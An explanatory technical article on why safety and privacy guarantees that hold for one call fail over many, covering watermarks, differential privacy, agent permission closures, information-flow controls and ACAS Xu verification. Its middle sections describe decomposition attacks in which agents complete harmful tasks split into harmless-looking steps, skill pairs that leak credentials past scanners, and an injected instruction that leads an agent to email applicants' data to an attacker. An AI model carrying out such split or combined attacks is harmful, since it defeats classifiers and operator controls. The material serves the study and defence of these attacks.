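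Wu and colleagues' benchmark, UWBench, measures the effect. One of its tasks is translation, scored by BLEU, which rates agreement with a reference translation from 0 to 100. With one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, the model scored 20.4 with the SynthID watermark and 20.2 without it. With 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts, SynthID moved a prompt's average score by about 2.5 points. Two copies of the unmarked model differed by 0.12 points on the same measure.

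The measure counts changes in both directions, so this doesn't mean that the translations got worse. A fixed key seems to favour good translations of some sentences and poor translations of others. Someone who requests many answers to average out the model's randomness will not average out the effect of the key. With only ten prompts, the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Watermarks that no feasible test can find

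Cryptographers would call the single-output guarantee security against a one-time attack, and *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) defines it that way. *PMark* (2025) describes two intermediate guarantees, one for n answers to the same prompt and a stronger one for n answers to any series of prompts. The strongest guarantee in common use is undetectability. As the survey *SoK* (2024) defines it, no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, except with negligible probability. The algorithm may choose each prompt based on earlier answers, and the number of calls doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

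This is compatible with the impossibility result. Under a fixed key the two distributions still differ, and someone with unlimited computing power could find the difference. Undetectability means only that finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

Golowich and Moitra describe the first scheme of this kind, by Christ, Gunn and Zamir. It relies mainly on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Once the text produced so far is unpredictable enough, the scheme feeds it into this function with the key, and the result determines the next tokens. Two answers to the same prompt almost always begin differently, so the function returns unrelated numbers for them. Every such watermark needs text with some unpredictability, so the scheme couldn't work for a single coin toss.

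An undetectable watermark does not noticeably worsen the result of any composition of calls that is feasible to compute. If a program took a thousand outputs and did noticeably worse with watermarked ones, running it would be a way to detect the watermark, which contradicts the guarantee. *Reject and Report* (2026) proves undetectability for an image watermark against adaptively chosen prompts. The proof replaces parts of the watermark with true randomness one at a time and shows that no efficient adversary could notice any of the replacements.

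These proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions, and the early schemes were fragile. Kuditipudi and colleagues report that in Christ and colleagues' scheme, changing one token in a block of text destroys the watermark in the next block. Golowich and Moitra give an undetectable scheme that survives changes to a constant fraction of the tokens, if the model's vocabulary is large enough and the text is unpredictable enough.

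### Adding up privacy losses

Differential privacy limits how much any one record in a dataset can affect what a computation releases. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ by one record. A randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, adding or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. A hospital counting patients with some disease could achieve this by adding random noise to the count. A positive δ allows a small probability of a larger change.

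When someone asks several questions about the same records, the losses add, a rule called basic composition. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 10, which permits a factor of about 22,000.

Advanced composition gives a better total for many questions, in exchange for a slightly larger δ. For n answers at ε each, and any δ′ above zero that the designer chooses, the total is

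ε × √(2n × ln(1/δ′)) + n × ε × (e^ε − 1)

and the n separate δs and δ′ add up to the total δ. With n = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the square root is about 48.0, so the first term is 4.80. The second term is 10 × 0.105, or 1.05. The total is about 5.9 instead of 10, and the permitted factor drops from 22,000 to about 350.

The improvement is possible because noisy answers partly cancel out. One answer may suggest that a patient's record is in the data and the next that it isn't, much as the biased model in Cohen's proof returned the wrong bit 46.4% of the time. The evidence therefore builds up more slowly than if every answer pointed the right way. With these values of ε and δ′, basic composition gives the smaller total up to 28 questions, and advanced composition does from 29 onwards. Neither helps much for 10,000 questions, where the total is 1,000 under basic composition and about 153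 under advanced composition.

Both results hold when an analyst chooses each question after reading the earlier answers, because every answer gets fresh noise and meets its own bound regardless of what came before. A database can therefore enforce a leakage budget, a cap on the total information released over all calls. It sets a total ε, subtracts the ε of each answer, and refuses any question that would exceed the total. With basic composition, analysts can also choose the ε for each question after seeing earlier answers. The advanced formula above assumes that these values are fixed beforehand, so choosing them along the way requires a more careful stopping rule.

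The database can enforce the budget without analyzing what the questions mean together or why people ask them. But everyone who might share answers has to draw on the same budget. Once it is used up, the database must stop answering questions about those records, however useful the next answer might be.

A guarantee that resembles differential privacy doesn't necessarily hold for a series of calls just because it holds for each one. In *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) study a relaxed version of differential privacy that would require a model to credit any work on which its output significantly depends. They prove that a model can meet this requirement for each next token and still violate it for the text as a whole.

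### Why later calls don't use up privacy in training

A chatbot that consulted a private database on every call would soon exhaust any reasonable privacy budget. A provider can avoid this by applying differential privacy during training. The privacy losses from the many noisy training steps add up, but the provider decides how many steps there are and releases only the finished model.

Everything afterwards is post-processing. Let f be any procedure that uses the finished model, along with prompts, random numbers and whatever else the user has. If f doesn't return to the training data, then

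P(f(M(D)) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(f(M(D′)) is in S) + δ

with the same ε and δ as before. The procedure f may consist of one call or a billion, with each prompt depending on all the earlier answers. Near access-freeness limits what each answer reveals, so a user can collect a little from every call. Private training limits what the model itself contains about any one record, and no number of calls can extract more than that.

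The guarantee covers only the training records, not documents that an application places in the model's context. Training on the same records again adds to the privacy loss. The guarantee also applies to each record separately, so if the same paragraph occurs in ten records, the protection for that paragraph weakens from ε to 10ε.

### A clean room for honest users

Cohen uses post-processing to build a copyright guarantee that holds for any number of calls. The idea comes from reverse engineering, where a company may give engineers in a "clean room" a description of a competitor's product but not the product itself. If the engineers produce something similar, they didn't copy the competitor's product.

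For each copyrighted work c, imagine that a user works as they really do, but with a model whose training data contained neither c nor anything derived from it. Let β be an upper limit on the probability that the user's final product would resemble c, or any other protected work that the training data gave no access to. β is small for a careful user and close to 1 for someone who pastes in a poem and asks for a copy, whom the guarantee rightly doesn't protect.

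Cohen also requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any given copyrighted work. Removing that item leaves a neighbouring dataset, so differential privacy applies. With private training, the user's probability of copying a particular work in the training data is at most e^ε × β + δ. Adding this up over the N copyrighted works to which the data gives access, and adding β for all other works, gives

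probability of copying anything ≤ (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

Cohen illustrates this with ε = 5 and N = 200,000. Cohen says a novelist who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk of copying needs a β of about 10⁻¹⁵, and someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk needs about 10⁻⁶. These figures don't follow from the formula. Since e⁵ is about 148, the formula multiplies β by about 30 million. Even with δ at zero, the novelist needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the toast writer about 3 × 10⁻⁹. At the printed value of 10⁻⁶, the toast writer's bound would be about 30, which doesn't limit the risk because a probability can't exceed 1.

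The correction makes the guarantee noticeably less practical. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. If so, the toast writer could easily achieve the printed figure, but the corrected one is near the limit of what Cohen thinks possible. The novelist could achieve neither. However, Cohen calls the factor N unreasonably pessimistic, since most works in a dataset are unrelated to what a user is writing.

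The number of calls doesn't appear in the formula because β describes everything the user does, from the first prompt to the finished work. The number of calls may still matter indirectly. A user who generates a thousand drafts and publishes them all has more chances of an accidental resemblance, even in the clean room, so their β is probably higher.

Nobody can check a user's β, including the user. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is hopeless. Fine-tuning is more realistic, although the guarantee then doesn't cover whatever the original model had memorised.

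### A budget for dangerous knowledge

It would be convenient to treat dangerous knowledge in the same way, with a total that each answer draws down. Glukhov and colleagues attempt this with their measure of leakage, which tracks how far an adversary's beliefs move towards a harmful answer. Suppose that a safeguard keeps the expected leakage of any single reply below ε, for every question and for every set of initial beliefs under consideration. They prove that for k replies

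expected total leakage ≤ k × ε + a dependence term

The dependence term measures how much the replies reveal about one another to someone who already has the answer to the harmful question. It is zero if the replies are independent given that answer, or if the model's replies are deterministic. It can also make up the entire total, as in the earlier example of the secret 1011, split into two random-looking shares. Either share alone leaks nothing, so ε and k × ε are both zero. Together the shares identify the secret with certainty from sixteen possibilities, so they leak ln 16, or 2.77. All of this leakage comes from the dependence term, because anyone who has the secret can calculate the second share from the first.

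To keep the expected leak from each reply within ε, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique that lets people answer sensitive survey questions while keeping their true answers private. The safeguard returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something useless, such as an empty string. If the most revealing answer would leak w in expectation, it sets t to ε/w, or to 1 if ε is larger than w.

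Suppose one answer could take an adversary from 25% confidence to certainty, so w is 1.39. If the provider wants to keep the expected leakage over 100 calls to a tenth of that, each call may leak 0.00139 on average, and t is 0.1%. An adversary who asks the same question 100 times has a 9.5% chance of getting the answer. The bound still holds, because it limits only the average leakage and allows an occasional complete disclosure.

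An honest user in this example gets one real answer per thousand requests. Allowing more calls doesn't help, because t has to shrink in proportion. The expected number of real answers over 10,000 calls is still 0.1. The provider could apply the safeguard only to sensitive questions, but it would then have to recognise them, which the budget was supposed to make unnecessary.

A cleverer safeguard could let honest users learn more, but only up to a limit. Glukhov and colleagues prove that under any safeguard of this kind, what an honest user can learn from a reply is at most ε plus two other quantities. The first is how uncertain the answer to the user's question remains once the answer to the harmful question is known. The second is how much the reply supports harmless answers to the harmful question. A vaccine researcher whose question is almost the same as a weapon maker's can therefore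 learn little more than ε.

Even a provider willing to accept this tradeoff would struggle to calculate it. The value of w is a maximum over every possible question and every set of beliefs an adversary might start with. Testing a sample of questions gives only a lower limit on w, and underestimating w makes t too large. The dependence term is even harder to calculate because it involves combinations of questions, whose number grows exponentially with k. The provider also needs a list of harmful questions and their answers. The theorem also assumes that the k questions are fixed in advance, but in Glukhov and colleagues' own decomposition attack, the adversary can read the answers from one round before writing the questions for the next.

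Differential privacy avoids these difficulties because it limits a quantity its designers can control, the influence of a single record. They can define a record, cap its influence and add noise to match, and the guarantee holds whatever an adversary believes. Dangerous knowledge has no unit comparable to a record, and training a model with differential privacy wouldn't remove it. The model may still learn anything that many documents have in common, and thousands of textbooks contain the chemistry behind a poison.

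## Permitted actions that combine into a forbidden one

Suppose a company lets an AI agent read an employee's private files and send messages on the employee's behalf. Each permission is reasonable by itself. But if the agent reads a salary file and pastes its contents into a message to an outsider, it has leaked the file using only permitted actions.

Combinations of actions are easier to monitor than combinations of answers. Someone who splits up a harmful question can combine the answers where the operator can't see. But an agent's actions change files, databases and accounts that the operator controls, so the operator can record them all and check each new action against the record. The operator still has to specify which combinations are dangerous.

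### Computing what a set of permissions can reach

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models an agent system as a set of capabilities and rules. A capability is anything the system can do, such as searching for flights. Each rule has preconditions and results, and fires only when all its preconditions are present. The closure of a starting set is everything the system can eventually reach from it. Software computes the closure by firing every rule whose preconditions are present, adding the results to the set, and repeating until nothing new appears.

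In Spera's example, a travel agent starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. The closure grows in five steps:

1. Understanding the request unlocks flight search, hotel search and a visa check.
2. The profile and the two searches together unlock a price comparison.
3. The price comparison and the visa check together unlock flight booking. The price comparison alone unlocks hotel booking.
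4. The two bookings together unlock an itinerary. Flight booking also unlocks travel insurance, and hotel booking unlocks local recommendations.
5. The two bookings and the insurance together unlock a discounted package.

No rule adds anything more, so the closure has twelve capabilities.

To define safety, the operator marks some capabilities as forbidden. A starting set is safe if its closure contains none of them. Let r be reading a private file, s sending a message and l leaking the file. The only rule is that r and s together produce l, which is forbidden. Then

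closure of {r} = {r}
closure of {s} = {s}
closure of {r, s} = {r, s, l}

The union of the first two sets is unsafe, even though each set is safe on its own. An operator who approved one agent with r and another with s could therefore create an unsafe system by letting them work together.

This can happen only if some rule has more than one precondition. If every rule had just one, any forbidden capability reachable from the union would be reachable from a single capability in it. That starting capability belongs to one of the two original sets, so that set would already have been unsafe. Removing capabilities from a safe set never makes it unsafe, because no new rules can fire.

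Spera found joint preconditions in 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks. The rate was 47.4% in the first benchmark and 36.5% in the second. An automated rule identified the dependencies in the first benchmark, and annotators checked only a tenth of that sample. Most such dependencies are presumably as harmless as the price comparison, so the overall figure does not measure how often tools combine dangerously. It does suggest that a safety model based on individual capabilities would misrepresent a large share of ordinary tool use.

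Spera acknowledges that the three-capability example is not new mathematics. The same thing happens in logical systems of if–then rules, and security researchers have studied attackers who combine privileges for decades. Spera has a commercial interest in the framework, which is the subject of a provisional patent.

The main practical limit is that someone must write the rules in advance. If nobody realised that an agent could leak a file through a calendar invitation, the closure won't include that leak. Computing a closure is fast, so an operator can repeat the check whenever an agent gets a new tool. But the result describes only what the agent could do, so in the example above the check would flag every agent that can both read private files and send messages, which includes most useful office assistants.

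### Agents that receive a harmful task in pieces

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested whether agents carry out a harmful task when they are given it one step at a time. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company with working databases, file storage, chat and code repositories. A language model split each task into six subtasks on average. The agent received each subtask in a new conversation, so it had no memory of the earlier subtasks, but their effects remained in the company's files and databases. Each of three safety classifiers labelled about 97% of the subtasks harmless when judging them separately.

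The table gives the share of tasks each agent refused and the share it completed. A divided task counts as refused if the agent refused any of its subtasks.

| Agent's model | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Completed, whole | Completed, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
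| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

A task counted as completed only if the agent met every condition, so an incomplete attack could still do damage. Claude Opus 5 completed 43% of the divided tasks but met 62% of their conditions.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than their developers' smaller models, but refusals explain only part of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol refused a step in 17% of tasks and failed another 35% because it made mistakes carrying them out. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the two models' lower success to overthinking. If they are right, later models that make fewer mistakes could complete more of these attacks, unless they also get better at recognising them.

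As a baseline, an eight-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed completed none of the undivided tasks, so the weakest attackers couldn't complete them alone. But people can now download much stronger models. One of these, Qwen3-Coder-30B, completed 16% of the undivided tasks without having its refusals removed. The benchmark therefore doesn't establish how much a commercial agent adds to what a well-equipped attacker could do without one.

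### Skills that are harmless separately

Dangerous combinations can also arise when someone installs components from different developers. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and public marketplaces offer thousands of them. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched 4,000 skills for pairs that might together cause one of eight kinds of harm, such as leaking credentials or destroying files. In one such pair, much like the salary-file example, the first skill loads settings that include access keys, and the second sends data to an outside address.

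When the prompt described only a harmless task, pairs of skills chosen for their complementary functions caused the harm 17.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% for random pairs. The rate for random pairs is closer to the risk of an accident, although people don't choose skills at random either.

Three security scanners each passed about 98% of the chosen skills. Even if every flagged skill had belonged to a different pair, each scanner would have flagged only about 4% of pairs, so it must have passed most of the harmful pairs. After an automated process rewrote both skills in each pair to work together, the harm rate rose to 52.3%, but each scanner still passed at least 92% of the skills.

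The rate of harm also depends on the underlying model. With prompts that helped connect the two skills, unmodified pairs caused harm 27.9% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini. Zhou and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how well each model connects the functions of several skills, an ability that also makes a model useful for ordinary work.

### Following the data

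A scanner inspects skills before the agent runs, while other controls operate during the run. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes one, Progent, which checks the name and arguments of each tool call against written rules. To tell whether a message contains the salary file, a system also needs to track where the message's contents came from.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that does this with labels. Each label records who may read a piece of data and whether it came from a trusted source. Anything derived from several inputs gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before the agent sends data, FIDES checks that every recipient may read it.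 It also blocks consequential actions, such as payments, if untrusted text may have influenced the decision to take them.

In the salary example, a message that includes the file's contents also carries the file's label. FIDES therefore blocks a message to an outsider but allows one to a colleague who has permission to read the file.

Labels are hard to track through a language model, because any part of the input might have influenced the output. The cautious solution is to give each output the combined label of everything in the context. But then a single private file or a stranger's email restricts everything the agent does afterwards. FIDES reduces this problem by storing restricted data in variables, so that the main model handles only the variable names. If a task depends on the contents, a second model without tools reads them. The operator can limit this model's reply to yes or no,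 or to a choice from a short list.

Costa and colleagues measured how much policy checks reduce task completion on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests agents on everyday tasks and on prompt injections. Without the checks, a simple agent based on GPT-4o completed 84% of tasks, averaged over four areas of work, but 152 attacks succeeded. With the checks, no attacks succeeded, but the simple agent completed only 42% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. A stronger model reduced this loss. In the travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1.

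CaMeL, another system, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. One model turns the user's request into a short program, and a second model without tools processes the data. Software runs the program, tracks the origin of each value and checks each tool call against policies before making it. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo.

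Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with newer models. On industrial maintenance tasks that several agents shared, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures occurred because an agent committed to a plan before it saw data that required a different one. The researchers ran CaMeL without any rules on where data may go, so adding such rules could lower the success rate further.

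Tracking must also continue when one agent hands work to another. In one test, three agents each ran CaMeL, but the first included text from a database in its instructions to another. The receiving agent treated this text as part of its user's request and emailed job applicants' data to an attacker. A version that passes such text separately from the instructions prevented all attacks of this kind in the tests, but it also lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

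FIDES doesn't track what people can infer from an agent's choices. Suppose the agent invites Dan to lunch only if a private file mentions him. The invitation contains nothing from the file, but Dan can infer from it that the file mentions him. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would prevent almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. One such yes-or-no choice reveals at most one bit, but twenty can distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to reveal a six-digit code. A policy that exempts yes-or-no replies because each reveals so little therefore also needs to limit the total information they leak.

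### Rules that depend on earlier actions

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that flow tracking must be paired with access rules. Ordinary access rules depend only on the current request, but others depend on what the person has already done.

The classic example comes from finance, where an analyst with inside information about one company must not advise its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this into a rule for computers. It groups competing companies into classes and lets each user access the data of at most one company per class. A new user can open any company's files, but opening Oil Company A's blocks access to Oil Company B's, and vice versa. The user can still open Bank A's files, since banks are in a different class. To apply the rule, the system has to record which companies' files each user has opened.

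Two users can still get around this rule together. Suppose one can read Oil Company A's files, the other can read Oil Company B's, and both have access to Bank A's. If the first user copies Oil Company A's data into Bank A's files, the second can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore add a second rule, which bars users from writing to one company's files while they can read confidential data about another. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objects that this second rule lets each user write to only one file, and only early in the system's life.

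An operator could treat private files and outside messaging as competitors in this sense, so that an agent that has used one may not use the other. This would prevent both the salary leak and the lunch signal, because the agent could not send any outside messages after reading a private file. But it would also block harmless messages.

Brewer and Nash require the access record to be kept for each person, whatever program they use. Otherwise, someone could read both oil companies' files by opening them in different programs. An agent operator who keeps a separate history for each conversation creates the same loophole. The simulated attacker in DecompBench starts a new conversation for every step.

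*Trident* (2026) applies history-dependent rules to agents. Its policy is a state machine whose current state records how far the task has progressed. The policy can also save values from one call to check later ones. For example, it could save the amount on an approved invoice and then allow only a payment of that amount. An administrator sets outer limits that neither the agent nor the user can change.

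Trident allows a call only if the policy explicitly permits it in the current state. It therefore refuses dangerous sequences that nobody anticipated, which a list of forbidden sequences would let through. It also refuses useful steps that nobody anticipated, unless someone approves them and they stay within the administrator's limits.

### Caps on totals

An agent that may spend up to $100 at a time can spend $100,000 in a thousand payments. With a cumulative cap, software keeps a running total and blocks any payment that would bring the total above, say, $500. The total starts at zero and no permitted payment can take it past $500, so the cap holds for any number of payments in any order. The software doesn't have to judge what the payments are for. The same method can limit how many records an agent deletes or how many files it reads.

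A $500 cap can still fail if the software applies it carelessly. Suppose the agent has spent $430 and requests two payments of $40 at the same moment. If the software checks both before updating the total, it approves both and spending reaches $510. It should therefore reserve the money for one payment before checking the next. A daily cap that resets at midnight lets the agent spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. Ten agents with separate caps can together spend $5,000, so the cap should apply to the account that bears the loss.

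A cap is no protection if the harm doesn't depend on the amount. An agent that deletes a single log entry to hide a theft will stay below any practical limit on deletions.

Each remedy therefore catches different combinations:

| Combination | Flow labels | History-dependent rules | Caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a private file and sending its contents to an outsider | Caught | Caught if the rules forbid messages after private reads | Missed if the file is small |
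| Reading a private file and sending an unrelated message | Allowed if the file stayed out of the model's context | Blocked by the same rule, though harmless | Allowed |
| Sending a message only if a private file contains a certain word | Missed | Caught by the same rule | Number of signals limited |
| Making a hundred small payments | Missed | Missed unless the rules keep a total | Caught |
| Changing a record and deleting the log entry about it | Missed if a trusted user requested both | Caught if the rules cover this sequence | Missed |
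| Combining public records that together reveal a private fact | Missed, since combined public data stays public | Caught if the rules keep these records apart | Caught only if it takes many records |

FIDES and CaMeL mainly defend against outsiders who plant instructions in an agent's data, and they assume the user is trustworthy. In DecompBench, the user is the attacker, so a check that each action follows from trusted instructions would pass every step, although limits on who may read data would still apply. Almost half of the DecompBench tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records, where much of the harm comes from changing records rather than disclosing them. History-dependent rules and caps are probably better suited to those tasks, but Kothamasu and colleagues left defences to future work.

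## A system verified for one step and run in a loop

Most safety checks track the quantity that matters less directly than a spending cap does. In a closed loop, each output changes the input of the next call. An output can therefore be acceptable when the system produces it but later lead to a situation where no output can prevent harm.

The best-studied example is an aircraft system, ACAS Xu. Researchers first proved properties of its individual outputs, and others later analysed which states the whole loop can reach.

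### Proofs about one advisory

ACAS Xu helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Once a second, it takes the distance, direction, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (carry on), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second. The original design looked up each advisory in a very large table. To save memory, engineers compressed the table into 45 small neural networks. The system chooses which network to use based on its previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same altitude.

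In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of an early prototype of these networks. Each network has 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we fix which case applies to each unit, the network is a set of linear equations, but there are 2^300 combinations of cases. The Reluplex algorithm searches for an input that violates the property. It temporarily allows values that don't fit a unit's rule, corrects them one unit at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when it has to. Ruling out every input in the specified range proves the property for that range.

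Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course. Another property studied in this work is that the system advises a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Each of these properties concerns a single advisory. A controller that alternated between weak left and weak right turns would satisfy the last property every second, yet the aircraft would fly almost straight at the intruder.

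### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advisories instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A near mid-air collision meant that the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. The method starts from these collisions:

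1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small cells by position, speed, heading and last advisory. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on the grid points, and keep only the states in which the system would have issued the advisory that leads to the cell.
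4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that cell. If the search reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found an encounter that starts normally and ends in a near-collision.

The search analyses a slightly different system because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran used the original networks to replay the encounters it found. If the original networks avoided the collision, they made the grid finer and searched again. They usually found a real failure in less than a minute.

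In one of these failures, both aircraft are at the same altitude. The system's own aircraft flies at 114 feet per second, and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second.

| Step (one per second) | Advisory | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear of conflict | 61,462 feet |
| 8 | Weak right | 54,540 feet |
| 30 | Weak right | 32,849 feet |
| 55 | Strong right | 7,604 feet |
| 59 | Weak right | 3,418 feet |
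| 62 | Strong right | 253.5 feet |

Based on the starting positions and speeds, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet from the slower aircraft if the slower aircraft had flown straight on. Instead, the system turned the slower aircraft right for 54 seconds, through a total of 88.5 degrees, and into the intruder's path. One second of gentle turning at 54,540 feet is harmless, but repeating the advice created the danger.

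Another failure took 159 seconds and probably had a different cause. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, this number jumped from one end of the range to the other, although the physical situation had hardly changed. The advisory switched from weak left to strong right, and a near-collision followed a few seconds later.

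Random testing would have missed some of these cases. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 near-collisions on average. When their altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, so at least nine in ten batches of that size would have contained none. These results concern an early prototype and don't show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

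### When a proof about one step is enough

A proof about single steps covers the whole run if it establishes an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Because each step preserves the condition, it holds after any number of steps. To guarantee safety, the condition must also exclude every failure.

Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 50 litres. The valve that fills it moves slowly, so the flow can change by at most 2 litres a minute from one minute to the next. A controller designed to fill the tank quickly opens the valve further whenever the level one minute later will still be at most 100 litres.

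| Minute | Flow during the minute | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 52 |
| 2 | 4 | 56 |
| 3 | 6 | 62 |
| 4 | 8 | 70 |
| 5 | 10 | 80 |
| 6 | 12 | 92 |

Every step passes the check, but in minute 7 the flow can't be lower than 10, so the level reaches at least 102 and the tank overflows. "The level is at most 100" holds at the start, but it isn't an invariant, because it doesn't include the flow.

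A better condition is that the tank would not overflow if the valve started closing now, as fast as it can. From a flow of f, closing the valve adds (f − 2) + (f − 4) + … + 2 litres, which equals (f/2) × (f/2 − 1). The condition is therefore

level + (f/2) × (f/2 − 1) ≤ 100

At the start the left side is 50. The new controller makes a change only if the condition will still hold afterwards, and otherwise closes the valve by 2. Closing is always allowed because the water that flows in during that minute was already part of the sum, so the left side stays the same. After minute 5 the left side is 80 + 5 × 4 = 100. Another increase would bring it to 92 + 6 × 5 = 122, so the controller doesn't make it, even though the level would be only 92. It starts closing the valve instead, and the level rises to 88, 94, 98 and 100, where it stops. If the valve could also drain the tank, a mirror-image condition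 would protect the lower limit.

For ACAS Xu, an invariant would be a set of encounters that includes every possible start and no near-collisions, and that no advisory can lead out of. Bak and Tran proved that one exists for a restricted case. When the aircraft using the system flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, all 3.7 million searches backward from near-collisions ended without reaching a starting state. The check took about 32 minutes. The states that the system can reach in this case form an invariant. The proof applies to the version that rounds its inputs, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the product. At 964 feet a second, the original networks could again cause a near-collision.

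### Bounding the chance of ever failing

If each step preserves the condition only with high probability, the risk of failure grows with the number of steps. A controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year. If it has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure at each step, it has an even chance of failing within about eight days, and its chance of surviving the year is about 2 in 100 trillion. Keeping the yearly risk below 1% would require a failure chance of about 3 in 10 billion per step.

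Some systems do much better than this because they rarely fail from a good state and tend to return to one after a disturbance. A barrier certificate uses this tendency to bound the risk of the whole run. It is a function B that gives every state a danger score, with three properties:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every failed state.
- From any state that hasn't failed, the average of B after the next step is no higher than B now.

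A random quantity with the third property is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality then gives

probability of ever failing ≤ B(starting state)

We can see why by freezing each run when B reaches 1. The average of B over all runs still can't exceed its starting value. B is at least 1 in each failed run and at least 0 in every other run, so the share of failed runs can't exceed the starting value either. This is true after any number of steps, so it is also true of an unlimited run. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses the same argument for a general threshold, where the bound is the starting value divided by the threshold.

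Suppose a drone hovers beside a wall. Each second, a gust pushes it one metre closer with probability 1/3, and otherwise its controller moves it one metre away. Let B be (1/2)^d, where d is the distance in metres. One metre closer doubles B and one metre further away halves it, so its average after a step is

1/3 × 2B + 2/3 × B/2 = B

B is 1 at the wall, so from 20 metres away the chance of ever hitting the wall is at most (1/2)^20, about one in a million. This bound covers the entire flight, however long it lasts, whereas the controller in the earlier example had that chance of failing every second.

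The result depends on the drone's freedom to drift away. If a fence stops it from going more than 20 metres from the wall, a step at the fence can raise B or leave it unchanged, but not lower it. The third property fails, and the drone will eventually hit the wall, because 20 gusts in a row will happen sooner or later. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that requiring a supermartingale at every step can make certificates hard to find. A common relaxation lets the average of B rise by up to c per step, which gives

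probability of failing within n steps ≤ B(starting state) + n × c

For the fenced drone, c is a third of (1/2)^20. The bound is about 2.7% for a day, but for a year it exceeds 100% and is useless.

With a certificate, engineers don't have to calculate the exact failure probability, which is often infeasible. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that, for one class of systems and a fixed period, a suitable certificate exists whenever the system meets its safety target with some margin. But engineers still need an accurate model of each step. If the probability of a gust were 40% instead of a third, the risk for the unfenced drone would rise from one in a million to about one in 3,300, and at 50% a collision would be certain.

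### Errors that build up in delegated work

Nobody has such a model for a language model that edits a report or runs a business. The state is a whole document or account, and software can't easily check a condition such as "the report still means the same thing". Researchers run the loop and measure what happens instead of relying on a proof.

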